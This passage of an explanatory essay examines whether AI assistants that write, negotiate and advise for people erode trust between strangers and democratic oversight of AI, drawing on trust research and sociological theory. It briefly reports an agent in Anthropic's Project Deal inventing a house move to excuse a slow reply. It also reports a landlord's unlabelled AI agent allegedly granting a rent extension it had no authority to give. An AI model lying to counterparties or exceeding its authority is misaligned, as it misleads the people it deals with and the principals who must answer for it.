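# AI intermediaries, trust between strangers, and the democratic oversight of AI

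## What generalized trust is, how it is measured, and where AI comes between people

Generalized trust, often called social trust, is the belief that one can trust most people, including strangers. People rely on it when they rent a room, buy a used car or lend a tool to a new neighbour. AI systems now mediate many such dealings by drafting messages, advising on choices and sometimes making the deal. One worry is that people who deal with each other through AI will come to trust strangers less, and that a less trusting public will be worse at supervising AI.

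Suppose the owner of a flat and a would-be tenant, who have never met, let their AI assistants negotiate the lease. The tenant's assistant writes a warm introduction and asks for a smaller deposit. The owner's assistant agrees to the smaller deposit but refuses to change the rent, and the lease is settled by evening. The owner now knows that somebody wants the flat and can probably pay for it. But neither person can tell whether the other is courteous or generous, because the software may have supplied those qualities. If they had haggled by phone, each would have formed at least a rough impression of how one stranger behaves when money is at stake.

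Landlords in the United States already use chatbots to deal with tenants, as Bisaha reported in *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*, describes the case of Laura Mack, a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent. Mack received emails from the leasing office allowing her to pay on November 30 and expressing sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling. Days later she received an eviction notice. A leasing agent then allegedly told her that an AI agent called Olivia had written the emails and had granted the extension by mistake. The complex had told residents about Olivia in December 2025, but the emails to Mack carried no AI label, and she thought someone in the office had written them. Hill (2026), in *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot*, also treats the unauthorized approval as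 an allegation, and Mack is fighting the eviction in court. She has good reason to think worse of this landlord, but it is much harder to say whether she has any reason to think worse of people in general.

### Kinds of trust

*Trust in Social Relations*, a review of the sociological research by Schilke, Reimann and Cook, defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone whose actions one does not control. Trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B about some matter x, as Mack trusted the leasing office about a date. In particularized trust, B is someone A knows or a member of A's own group, such as a sister, a colleague or a fellow churchgoer. In generalized trust, B can be almost anybody and x almost anything. Schilke and colleagues stress that the difference is a matter of degree, and that much everyday trust falls in between and applies to categories of people,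 such as coworkers or members of one ethnic group. Landlords could also be such a category, so a tenant might stop trusting landlords but still trust everyone else.

In *Alternative conceptions of generalized trust (and the foundations of the social order)*, the philosopher Marc Cohen objects to distinguishing generalized from particularized trust by who is trusted. A passenger who trusts an unknown taxi driver to go to the right address trusts one person to do one thing, just as someone might trust a sister with a loan. On this view, the passenger's trust is particularized, even though the driver is an outsider. Generalized trust, on one of the readings Cohen accepts, is the readiness to enter such relationships with outsiders at all. By this distinction, evidence that people trust a particular stranger less when an AI writes the stranger's messages is about a single relationship and does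 not by itself show that they trust most people less.

Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as parliaments, courts, police, regulators and the press. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, defines trust in both people and institutions as a belief that the other party will live up to one's expectations of good behaviour. But surveys measure the two separately, and a person can trust strangers without trusting parliament.

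Trustworthiness is how far a person honours the trust that others place in them. Others may trust that person more or less than their conduct warrants. If landlords start to hide behind software and break more promises, tenants who come to trust them less have noticed a real change, so a fall in trust is not harmful in itself. *Americans' Trust in One Another*, a Pew Research Center report (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025), makes the related point that some people trust too much and fall for scams, and that distrust can be a rational response to a hard life.

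### One question and two games

Most of what researchers know about generalized trust comes from one survey question. Interviewers offer two statements, "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people", and ask which comes closer to the respondent's view. National data go back to 1948. In Pew's 2023–24 poll, 34% of American adults said most people can be trusted.

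The question leaves both B and x blank, and Cohen notes that each respondent has to fill them in. Yet very few people skip it or report difficulty answering, and national results hold steady from one survey to the next. People are also more likely to return a lost wallet intact in countries where answers are more trusting. The question therefore measures something real, although philosophers and survey researchers do not agree on what it is.

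Economists prefer to measure trust by watching people put money at risk. In the trust game, which *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews at length, two anonymous players interact once. The trustor receives $10 and may send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much, if any, to return. If the trustor sends all $10, the trustee receives $30. Returning half leaves each player with $15, and returning nothing leaves the trustor with $0. A purely selfish trustee returns nothing, so a trustor who expects selfishness sends nothing. The trustor then finishes with $10 and the trustee with $0, when they could have shared $30. Economists use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

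Real players send and return more money than purely selfish players would. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game online with 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US. Trustors sent 60% of their money on average. Trustees, who in this version also started with ten units of their own, gave back 34% of what they had after receiving the transfer.

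In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player therefore earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get $5 each instead of $10. The game models many social problems well but measures trust imprecisely, because a player may defect out of greed or out of fear that the other will defect. The trust game separates these motives by giving the players different roles.

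Survey answers and behaviour in games can differ because respondents describe people in general with nothing at stake, while players decide how much real money to send to one stranger. The amount they send also depends on how generous they are and how much they mind being cheated, not only on their beliefs about other people.

Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by the economist James Cox in which some participants could send money on the usual terms to a recipient who could not return any. They sent $3.63 on average, against $5.97 in the ordinary trust game. By that comparison, about three fifths of what looks like trust could be generosity. Kovacs and colleagues likewise found that giving in a game of pure generosity predicted trustors' transfers better than their expected return did. Participants in another experiment also showed a dislike of betrayal, wanting better odds before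 relying on a person than before accepting a lottery with the same payoffs.

Studies conflict on whether the survey question and the game agree. Kovacs and colleagues found a significant positive correlation between the two. *The emergence of trust under conditions of distrust* found no such correlation. The "most people can be trusted" answer did not predict how many trusting moves players made, although players who agreed that one should be cautious with strangers made fewer. That sample was small and the analysis exploratory, so the larger study by Kovacs and colleagues deserves more weight. But a correlation does not make the measures interchangeable. If AI lowers transfers in an experiment, people may have become less generous rather than less trusting.

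### Three ways AI comes between people

AI can write for a person. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) uses a definition by Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues, in which a computational agent acts for a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". Two of the dimensions it borrows from them help in comparing cases. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, and autonomy is how far it works without the sender's supervision. A spelling corrector scores low on both. Olivia apparently scored high on both, composing whole emails that nobody in the office seems to have checked.

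AI can also decide for a person. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and how they liked to bargain. Claude agents representing the employees then haggled with one another and closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking anyone for approval. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods.

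Dealing through agents in that market could leave people with little or false information about each other. One participant wanted a friendly agent, so that coworkers would not take its owner for a haggler, and another told the agent to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on prices once the researchers allowed for the sellers' higher asking prices. A buyer could therefore infer little from the price about how hard the seller had meant to bargain. In talks over a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent blamed its slow reply on a house move it had made up.

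People were no better at judging their own results. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Someone who doesn't notice a poor deal has no reason to trust anyone less because of it. The participants were volunteers from one company who would see each other again at work, so the market is a poor guide to how strangers would fare.

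In the remaining form, AI replaces a person as adviser or source. A newcomer who might once have asked a neighbour which streets are noisy at night asks a chatbot instead. Consulting AI has become ordinary. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,505 American adults, in which 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. Among users, 49% said that AI had played a part in managing a medical condition and 17% in choosing a new place to live. The poll does not show how many of them would otherwise have asked another person, and some surely asked both.

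The forms overlap in practice. Olivia wrote the emails and, on the landlord's account, also made the decision.

### Oversight, and the three-link claim

Democratic oversight of AI means the ways citizens and accountable institutions learn what AI systems and their makers do, judge it, and force changes. Voters can remove representatives who neglect oversight. Legislatures write the rules, regulators enforce them, and courts decide who is responsible for harm. Much of the information comes from journalists, outside auditors, and workers who see faults from within and can report them.

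Mack's case shows several of them at work on a small scale. The local broadcaster WRAL obtained the emails and published the story, and Mack took the landlord to court. A state senator, Jim Burgin, condemned the eviction, but his "Bot Bill", which would require companies to tell people when they are communicating with an AI, has failed to advance in three years of attempts. People learned what had happened and judged it quickly, but they have barely begun to force changes. Many people expect little of such institutions. In a survey of 38 countries, the OECD (2026) found that close to 40% of people believe their legislature can hold the government to account, and about four in ten think it likely that their government regulates new technologies adequately. These figures measure trust in institutions, not respondents' trust in each other.

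The worry about AI and trust rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that AI mediation changes how people deal with one another, that those changes lower generalized trust, and that lower generalized trust weakens democratic oversight of AI.

To show that AI changes how people deal with each other, researchers have to compare people who deal through AI with similar people who deal directly, ideally assigning them at random. Project Deal compares strong agents with weak ones, and every version of its market had AI on both sides, so it does not make this comparison.

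To show that the changes lower generalized trust, researchers have to find a lasting spillover, meaning an effect that reaches strangers who had no part in the original exchange. A mechanism is plausible, since on one leading account people form their expectations of others partly from ongoing encounters. But *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cautions that improving a conversation need not improve the social environment around it. Likewise, making a conversation worse need not harm that environment. Answers to the standard question also change for many reasons, and researchers would have to distinguish an effect of AI from these other changes. Silver and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people the question in March 2020 and again in February 2025, and a quarter of them changed their answer, 14% towards trust and 11% away from it.

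To show that lower trust weakens oversight, researchers need a measure of oversight itself, such as complaints pursued or rules enforced, and a way to rule out other causes, which correlations alone cannot do. Among Americans who trust other people, 22% trust the federal government most of the time, compared with 11% of those who do not, but Silver and colleagues report no consensus on whether falling institutional trust lowers social trust or the reverse. They also find that social trust is only modestly associated with attending community meetings or working with others on local problems.

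Even if all three links hold, the combined effect may be small. For example, if AI mediation cut the share of trusting people by 4 percentage points, and trusting others made a person 10 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting, attendance would fall by 0.4 percentage points. AI could also harm oversight without affecting trust between strangers. If readers turn to chatbots for news and a local paper closes, nobody may be left to report an eviction like Mack's.

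## Sociological theories of what intermediaries do to trust

People dealt with strangers through intermediaries, such as banks and estate agents, long before AI. Sociologists have argued for decades about what such arrangements do to trust, and their theories offer mechanisms for the second of the three links, from changed dealings to lower generalized trust. Most of them wrote before AI assistants existed, so any prediction about AI has to be derived from their theories. Even when an intermediary works well and nobody gets cheated, some of the theories imply that its users will trust strangers more readily afterwards, and others imply the opposite.

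### From trusting people to trusting systems

Nobody can plan for everything other people might do. *Trust as a Social Reality* (Lewis and Weigert, 1985) explains the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that trust reduces this complexity. For example, a tenant who sends a deposit does not consider every way the landlord could misuse it, but acts as if the landlord won't. Her evidence never fully justifies this, so trust always involves a leap beyond what she knows. She makes the leap partly because she assumes that other people make it too.

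In a small community, the leap of trust rests on an emotional bond with a particular person, and a betrayal would hurt both sides. People in a large society meet too many strangers to form a bond with each. Luhmann argued that such societies therefore rely more on system trust, which is trust that things like money and law will work. Lewis and Weigert give the example of a person buying an appliance from an unknown salesperson because the manufacturer offers a warranty. People likewise sell houses to strangers because they know the state will enforce the contract.

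Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) separated confidence from trust. People have confidence when they rely on something without considering an alternative, as they do when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they knowingly take a risk they could have avoided, and when the possible loss is greater than the gain they hope for, as when they hire a babysitter. When things go wrong, people who had confidence blame outside causes, while people who trusted regret their choice. Luhmann thought that taking part in the economy or in politics requires confidence, whereas trust remains vital between people.

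Much reliance on AI looks like confidence in this sense. If every large landlord answers tenants through software like Olivia, the AI agent in the Mack case, a tenant has no alternative. When the software fails, she will probably blame the landlord or the technology, and she has no obvious reason to change her opinion of strangers. Luhmann's theory therefore allows for a benign outcome in which people stop assessing each other, rely on the system instead, and trust strangers as much as before. They may even trust strangers more, since Luhmann observed that people find it easier to trust in other relations when the law reliably protects rights and property. A buyer whose assistant checks the seller's title and holds back payment until delivery might risk buying from a seller she would otherwise have avoided.

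He also described a vicious circle. Economic and political systems need people who are willing to take risks, but people who lose confidence in a system may stop taking them, which makes the system work worse. He wrote that wealthy Brazilians were investing in superfluous apartment buildings instead of industry. But he denied that losing confidence must lead to losing trust. Someone can despise banks in general and be happy with the service at their own. Lewis and Weigert go further. They hold that trust in institutions supports trust between people, and that people will lose trust in each other as their institutions lose credibility. If they are right, bad AI in courts and banks could lower generalized trust even if AI never mediated between strangers.

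These theories are not evidence. Luhmann himself warned that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory, and Morgner complained in *Trust and Confidence* (2013) that researchers had still not worked out or tested how personal trust and system trust affect each other.

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Anthony Giddens (1990) accepted that modern life depends on trust in systems, but gave human beings a larger part in sustaining it. He uses the term expert systems for bodies of technical or professional knowledge that organize daily life, such as medicine and aviation. A person who walks upstairs at home relies on building codes they have never read. In most cases, though, the layperson eventually meets somebody who represents the system, such as a doctor or a member of a cabin crew. Giddens calls these meetings access points. Everyone understands that they are really relying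 on the system, but the representative's manner provides much of the reassurance. He suggests that the crew's calm cheerfulness probably reassures passengers as much as any announcement of safety statistics.

Giddens argues that people need the reassurance because trust in a system is less rewarding than trust in a person. A friend can respond to being trusted, but an expert system offers reliability without mutual involvement. When it fails someone, it can "answer back" only with statistics. Access points connect the two kinds of trust and are also where a system is most vulnerable. A customer who has bad experiences there may become cynical or leave. Giddens mentions a woman who learns to repair her own central heating because the experts she hires keep failing to fix it.

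A company that puts a chatbot at its access point removes the person whom customers might have come to trust. If the company is open about this, Giddens's theory suggests that customers will rely on the chatbot while it works and quickly turn cynical when it fails. But a company can also have the software imitate a person. Olivia's emails express the sympathy Giddens would expect from a good representative. A tenant who finds out that nobody felt that sympathy may then discount sincere kindness from the next letting agent, even though that agent is human.

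If manner counts for so much, a chatbot that never loses its temper might be a better representative than a tired clerk. But Giddens also thinks that meeting a person reminds the customer that fallible people run the system. A customer who deals only with fluent software loses that reminder and may trust the system more than it deserves.

Giddens's theory offers less on trust between strangers who meet as equals. He borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of civil inattention, in which two passers-by glance at each other and then look away to show that they mean no harm. AI that drafts messages doesn't affect this. But longer encounters with strangers depend on tact and polite ritual, and when writing assistants supply both, strangers lose a basis for trust. Giddens would expect people to make up for this by meeting in person, as business people do when they cross a continent to see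 colleagues they could have phoned. The employees in Anthropic's Project Deal met afterwards, but two strangers whose assistants arrange everything, including the courier, would not.

### Guardians and guarantees

An AI assistant that negotiates a lease is an agent in the economist's sense because it acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, Shapiro (1987) asks how principals protect themselves against agents who might cheat them or do poor work. They can do without agents, spread their risks, use agents they know, or write a contract. The last two remedies require the principal to choose the agent, instruct it and watch what it does. When principals can do none of this, they are left with what Shapiro calls impersonal trust. It is a matter of degree, and is purest when the principal deals only once but the agent deals constantly, the principal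 cannot judge the work, and the result is hard to undo.

By these criteria, using an AI assistant requires a lot of impersonal trust. A tenant might negotiate a lease only every few years, using a supplier's model that negotiates leases all day. The tenant cannot easily tell good bargaining from bad, and neither could the participants in Project Deal. The same supplier may also be serving the landlord, and Shapiro had already noted that an agent with many principals has no clear way to reconcile what they want.

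When principals cannot protect themselves, others such as licensing boards, auditors, inspectors and insurers do it for them. Shapiro calls these the guardians of trust. They require agents to put the principal's interests first, disclose honestly and be competent. For AI assistants, the equivalent protections might be a ban on steering tenants towards the supplier's business partners, a rule that software must identify itself, and an insurance fund for people whom the software misleads.

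The guardians need to be trusted too. A tenant who cannot assess an AI assistant cannot assess the firm that audits it either. Shapiro argues that guardians create new opportunities for abuse, and that people often respond to a failure of trust by conferring still more of it. This suggests that a scandal over an AI assistant would lead to demands for an auditor, and that a scandal over the auditor would lead to demands for someone to supervise auditors.

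Shapiro's theory implies that AI will multiply relationships of impersonal trust, but we cannot use it to predict how people will answer the survey question. She treats trust as a relationship that people enter "for whatever reason or state of mind". For example, someone may believe that most people are crooks and still keep money in a bank.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter held that personal relations produce most of the trust in economic life and that institutional safeguards merely substitute for trust. Shapiro replied in a footnote that a safeguard replaces trust only if it virtually eliminates the uncertainty or the need for an agent, and that any safeguard that only reduces the uncertainty encourages people to trust. This disagreement is central to the case of AI. If an AI marketplace refunds most of what a cheated buyer loses, Shapiro's reasoning implies that the refund helps buyers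 trust sellers, while Granovetter's implies that it reduces their need to trust them.

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi based his theory of generalized trust on a distinction between trust and assurance, which is close to one Granovetter made. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), which he wrote with Midori Yamagishi, defines trust as a bias towards thinking well of a partner about whom one knows too little, and assurance as the perception that the partner's incentives will make them cooperate. For example, a village shopkeeper who would lose every customer by cheating one of them gives them all assurance. The customers are safe, but they have learned little about whether the shopkeeper is honest, and less about whether strangers are.

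Yamagishi (2011), in *Trust*, applied the distinction to whole societies. He argued that people who live in networks of strong ties and constantly watch one another feel secure and mistake that security for trust. They also pass up better opportunities outside the network. He thought such networks were more important in Japan than in the United States, so he predicted, contrary to what many readers would expect, that Japan would have less generalized trust. In the 1994 survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans were more trusting of people in general, and the Japanese saw more use in dealing through personal relations. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that close networks were the cause.

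Experiments in both countries come closer to a test. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, studied whether people would stay with a partner they knew. As Cheshire and Cook (2004) describe it, participants could keep their partner or enter a pool of unknown partners, where they could expect to earn more. Participants gave up sizeable earnings to avoid being exploited. Under uncertainty, people with little general trust committed to a partner more often than people with a lot of it.

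That result supports only half of the theory, that people who distrust strangers seek out safe relations. The worry about AI depends on the other half, that people in safe relations come to distrust strangers, or at least never learn to trust them. Yamagishi (2011), in *Trust and Social Intelligence*, argues that people who expect the worst avoid risky dealings, so they never learn that they were too pessimistic. They also get no practice at telling honest people from dishonest ones. This makes them easier to cheat when they do deal with strangers, and being cheated confirms their distrust. Yamagishi argues that surveys and experiments contradict the belief, which most people seem to hold, that distrustful people are smarter. When he asked hundreds of Japanese students about a proverb that advises treating everyone as a thief, 66% thought that those who believed it were smarter than those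 who believed a trusting proverb.

AI could keep people from learning the same lessons. An assistant may screen out dubious sellers and a guarantee may refund losses from any it misses, so the user never has to judge anyone. In *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, Powers, Urquhart and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument, warning that people who delegate too much to large language models may lose some of their ability to make informed decisions about whom to trust, including in their personal relations. This warning is a hypothesis, since they reason from a general model of trust and offer their conclusions as a foundation for further study.

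*Social Networks and General Trust* (Suzuki, 2006) reports that some later social research outside the laboratory also failed to support Yamagishi's theory. It proposes that people can have both close committed relations and high general trust when they belong to several networks, some closed and some open. For example, a tenant who lets an AI assistant handle her lease may still play football every week with people she barely knows. If Suzuki is right, AI would have to take over a large part of someone's dealings with strangers before it did much harm to their general trust.

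A closed network also keeps its members away from outsiders, whereas an AI marketplace with good guarantees brings strangers together, perhaps far more often than they would have risked on their own. A buyer there might learn less about people from each dealing but have more dealings. Yamagishi's argument alone does not show which effect is larger, though experiments on contracts and rating systems are relevant.

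### How fewer dealings affect learning

A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the learning argument more exact. Someone is deciding whether to pay a stranger in advance. If the stranger is honest, the payer gains 1. If not, the payer loses 2.5, which meets Luhmann's condition that the possible loss exceed the gain. Call the probability that the stranger is honest p. Paying is worthwhile on average if

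p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2.5

and therefore if p is above 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

The payer doesn't know p and has to estimate it. Suppose they start with a Beta(2,2) belief, as if they had already met two honest strangers and two dishonest ones. Each new dealing adds one to the honest or dishonest count, and the estimate is the honest count divided by the total. The first estimate is therefore 2/4, or 0.5, which is too low to justify paying. A person who acted only on this calculation would never make a first payment, which is Yamagishi's trap. Assume, then, that the payer learns from dealings with little at stake, such as lending a neighbour a tool.

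Suppose 80% of strangers are honest. After 20 dealings, of which 16 go well, a person estimates that share at 18/24, or 0.75, and is willing to pay. If an AI assistant takes over 15 of the 20, the person sees only five dealings, of which four go well. The estimate is then 6/9, or 0.67, and the person refuses. Strangers are as honest as before and the assistant has done nothing wrong, but each refusal forgoes an average gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.3. If exactly four in every five dealings went well, the person would need to see more than ten to pass the threshold.

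If only 40% of strangers are honest, someone who has 20 dealings, 8 of them good, estimates the honest share at 10/24, or 0.42. Someone who has five dealings, 2 of them good, estimates it at 4/9, or 0.44. Both are right not to pay, since paying would lose 1.1 on average, but the person with less experience now thinks slightly better of strangers. With fewer dealings, people's estimates stay closer to where they started, whether strangers are more or less honest than they first assumed.

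This can hurt people who start out too trusting. Someone with a Beta(16,4) belief begins at 0.8. In the dishonest population, five dealings with 2 good ones lower the estimate only to 18/25, or 0.72, so they keep paying and losing money. Twenty dealings with 8 good ones would have lowered it to 24/40, or 0.60, and they would have stopped. So even if AI hides people's conduct from one another, whether generalized trust falls depends on what people believed beforehand and on how honest strangers are.

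Suppose an AI service holds each payment until the goods arrive, and all 20 dealings go well because of it. A buyer who credits the sellers will estimate strangers' trustworthiness at 22/24, or 0.92, even if only 40% of the sellers would have behaved well without the service. That buyer will trust strangers more and lose money outside the service. A buyer who credits the service learns nothing about strangers and stays at 0.5. Yamagishi's prediction therefore holds only if buyers notice why sellers behave well. If they don't, the guarantee raises generalized trust by leading them to overestimate how well strangers would behave without it.

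Luhmann would not consider the example a case of trust, because in his view someone who merely calculates has not yet trusted. The example also rests on the assumption that people learn about strangers only by dealing with them, which conflicts with two well-known theories in political science.

### Clubs and officials

Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000) traces generalized trust to taking part in groups. People who sing in a choir, serve on a committee or bowl in a league get used to doing favours without an immediate return, and they come to expect the same of others. On this theory, AI assistants that settle a lease for a landlord and tenant do little damage, because the two were unlikely to form a lasting association anyway. The damage is greater if a newcomer consults a chatbot and so never speaks to the neighbour who runs the choir. AI could also help, since a club secretary who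 hands the paperwork to an assistant may have time to recruit members.

Putnam and Yamagishi disagree less about close ties than they seem to. Putnam holds that these ties build trust, while Yamagishi holds that they crowd it out. But Putnam distinguished bonding ties, which hold similar people together, from bridging ties, which connect different groups, and one would expect mainly bridging ties to encourage trust in strangers. Both theories therefore give reason to worry about AI that helps people stay within their own circle.

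Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle, in *The State and Social Capital* (2008), explain trust between strangers by how citizens are treated by officials who apply the rules, such as police officers, judges and welfare administrators. A citizen who has to bribe a police officer may conclude that even people with a duty to be honest are not, and that others must be paying bribes to get by. Neither conclusion encourages trust in strangers, but citizens whom officials treat impartially can draw the opposite ones. One meeting with an official might affect a citizen's trust as much as many dealings with strangers, because citizens take it as a sign of how people in general behave.

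If fair institutions cause generalized trust, the AI systems that should affect it most are those in courts, police forces and benefit offices. A system that treated similar claims the same way could raise trust even though claimants never met a stranger, while one that wrongly accused members of an ethnic minority of fraud could lower it. A landlord's chatbot should have less effect than the court that decides whether the chatbot's promise is binding. But researchers find it hard to establish from national surveys that fair institutions cause trust. The argument also assumes that people will draw conclusions about other people from how software behaves. A citizen who sees a clerk refuse a bribe learns something about a person, but when software handles the claim, the citizen may admire the system without thinking any better of people.

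### Would less trust be a loss?

Russell Hardin doubted that the loss of generalized trust was a serious worry. He held that A trusts B when A believes that B has an interest in taking A's interests seriously, usually because B wants their relationship to continue. Yamagishi would call much of this "assurance" rather than trust. *Trust in Society*, a 2001 collection edited by Karen Cook, contrasts Hardin's view with that of David Messick and Roderick Kramer, who held that people often trust others because they presume them to be honest and moral. Hardin thought the generalized trust measured in surveys was little more than optimism about people one knows nothing about. He thought it more important that people be trustworthy, and that institutions make it safe to deal with those who may not be.

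Cook, Hardin and Margaret Levi argued in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that modern societies secure much of their cooperation through institutions, so people can trust one another less and still cooperate. By that reasoning, if AI assistants and guarantees let strangers deal with one another safely, more people might tell a pollster that "you can't be too careful" without anyone necessarily being worse off. Some political theorists would go further and welcome some distrust as useful to democracy.

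Yamagishi answers that people who deal only where they have a guarantee miss opportunities elsewhere. How much they miss depends on how much valuable cooperation no institution covers. Nobody insures a driver who stops to help a stranded stranger, or a resident who joins with neighbours she hardly knows to challenge a landlord. Cook and her colleagues have the better case for commerce, where guarantees are cheap and common, but their case is weaker for informal help and joint action, which are harder to put under contract.

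Technology may also change what people want from trust. John Danaher and Henrik Sætra argue in *Technology and moral change* (2022) that it can make trust easier or harder to establish, offer a substitute for it, make it seem scarcer or more plentiful, and disrupt the authorities who used to vouch for others. A refund guarantee, for example, is a substitute for trust. If machine-written kindness becomes common, people may come to value human kindness more, or they may just adjust. Once tenants assume that software wrote the landlord's email, they will learn nothing about the landlord from its warmth, but they won't be misled by it either.

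Such a change would make the survey evidence harder to interpret. A respondent in 1990 who said that most people can be trusted may have been thinking of a handshake deal, while one in 2030 might be thinking of strangers whom a platform has already checked. The share who agree could stay the same for decades even as people became much less willing to rely on a stranger without an intermediary's help.

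### The rival predictions

The clearest way to test Luhmann's view against Yamagishi's would be an experiment in which some people, chosen at random, deal with strangers for a year through an AI service with reliable guarantees, while others deal with strangers directly. Both groups would then deal with new strangers without the AI or the guarantees. If Luhmann's benign case is right, the people who used the service will trust at least as readily as the others. Yamagishi would expect them to trust less readily and to be worse at telling who is honest.

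| Theory | What AI mediation should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Luhmann | Reliable systems leave trust in strangers intact or make it easier | Users of reliable AI services trust strangers less once the service is gone |
| Giddens | Trust in organizations becomes thinner when customers no longer meet a person | Customers forgive failures as readily with a chatbot as with a human representative |
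| Shapiro | Reliance shifts to auditors, regulators and insurers; no clear prediction for generalized trust | People use AI agents widely without wanting anyone to supervise them |
| Yamagishi | Guarantees and screening stop people from learning whom to trust | Long use of guarantees leaves trust and judgement of strangers unchanged |
| Putnam | Trust falls if AI displaces association, and rises if AI supports it | People drop out of clubs and neighbourly contact, and trust holds steady |
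| Rothstein and Stolle | Trust follows how fairly AI-assisted officials treat people | Unfair automated decisions leave trust in strangers unchanged |
| Hardin and Cook | Trust may fall with little harm if institutions keep people honest | Cooperation declines along with trust, even where institutions work well |

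## Experiments on contracts and rating systems

Researchers have run short versions of that experiment, with contracts or ratings in place of AI. Participants trade with strangers for several rounds under an arrangement that penalizes cheating or makes it public. The experimenter then removes this protection and measures whether they trust new partners more or less readily than people who never had it. If they trust less, economists say the protection has crowded out trust. These experiments bear on the second of the three links because they measure how protected dealings affect later unprotected ones.

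### Binding contracts

According to Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015), participants in an early experiment, reported in Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one anonymous partner under either binding or non-binding contracts. Binding contracts secured cooperation but undermined trust. Non-binding contracts kept cooperation fairly high, and people stayed willing to cooperate after the contracts ended.

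The usual explanation is that people attribute their partner's cooperation to the binding contract. When the contract ends, they have had assurance, in Yamagishi's sense, but still know little about the partner's character. They may also wrongly conclude that they themselves cooperated only because they had to. Magee (2003) explains in *Doing Away with Lawyers* that an informal promise, by contrast, sets expectations for both sides but still lets each infer that the other means well.

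Since each participant had the same partner throughout, the experiment is better evidence about trust in a particular person than about trust in strangers.

### Guarantees that work half the time

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, found a different way that contracts can do harm. In their game, the first player decides whether to enter a contract, and the second then honours or breaks it. Staying out pays each player 50 cents, and an honoured contract pays each $1.50. If the second player breaks the contract, a card draw decides whether a court steps in. If it does, the first player still gets $1.50 and the second gets $1.20. If it doesn't, the first player gets 20 cents and the second gets $2.50.

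Suppose the court steps in half the time. A cheat expects 0.5 × $1.20 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.85, which beats the $1.50 for honesty. A first player who knows that the partner will cheat still expects 0.5 × $1.50 + 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.85, which beats staying out. First players therefore have no reason to be choosy, and cheats do better than honest people. If the court steps in only 10% of the time, a first player who deals with a cheat gets $0.33 on average, which is less than staying out. First players then have to look for honest partners, so honesty earns people contracts. At 90%, cheating pays only $1.33, so even selfish players keep their word. With these payoffs, enforcement is harmful when the court steps in between about 23% and 77% of the time.

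Bohnet and colleagues tested this on 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard. In five of the six sessions, players met a random partner each round. They played three rounds with weak (10%), medium (50%) or strong (90%) enforcement, then six rounds with weak enforcement for everyone. In those six rounds at Berkeley, 52% of pairings ended in an honoured contract if enforcement had been weak from the start, compared with 32% after strong enforcement and 13% after medium. At Harvard the figures were nearly the same, at 35% after weak enforcement and 33% after medium. Support for the idea is therefore uneven, although a regression on the pooled data found that second players were more likely to keep their word after a longer history of weak enforcement.

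The Berkeley session that began with strong enforcement also fits poorly with the idea that good contracts make people wary. In the first round after enforcement dropped to 10%, nine of the 14 first players still entered a contract, and seven of their partners cheated them. In the same round of the session where enforcement had always been weak, two of ten first players entered a contract. People who have just lost a reliable guarantee may trust too much, at least until someone cheats them.

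### Contracts, regular partners and ratings compared

Kuwabara asked whether ratings do the same damage as contracts. In the first study, 101 students acted as clients in a simulated online market for professional services. Each round, a client received 10 points and could spend any number on an agent's time, at one point an hour. For each hour, the client got back three points if the work was good and half a point if it was poor, but the agent earned twice as much for poor work. The agents were in fact programs that always did good work, so all the clients saw equally good behaviour.

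Kuwabara assigned the clients at random to four markets. The first had no protection. In the second, every transaction had a contract that gave the agent a 90% chance of a 10-point fine for poor work. Clients in the third dealt with the same agent every time, and clients in the fourth saw each agent's ratings and left their own. After eight rounds, clients in the three protected markets heard that no new agents were available there. They then moved to the unprotected market and hired strangers for three more rounds.

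Before the move, clients without protection spent 30% to 40% of their points, while those with contracts spent nearly all of theirs. Afterwards, spending fell sharply in all three protected groups. It fell most in the contract group, which ended up spending less than the clients who had never had protection. To measure trustworthiness separately, Kuwabara had another 83 students play the agents, with simulated clients, for 20 rounds before losing their protection.

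| Earlier market | Trust in new partners, against no protection | Trustworthiness towards new partners, against no protection |
|---|---|---|
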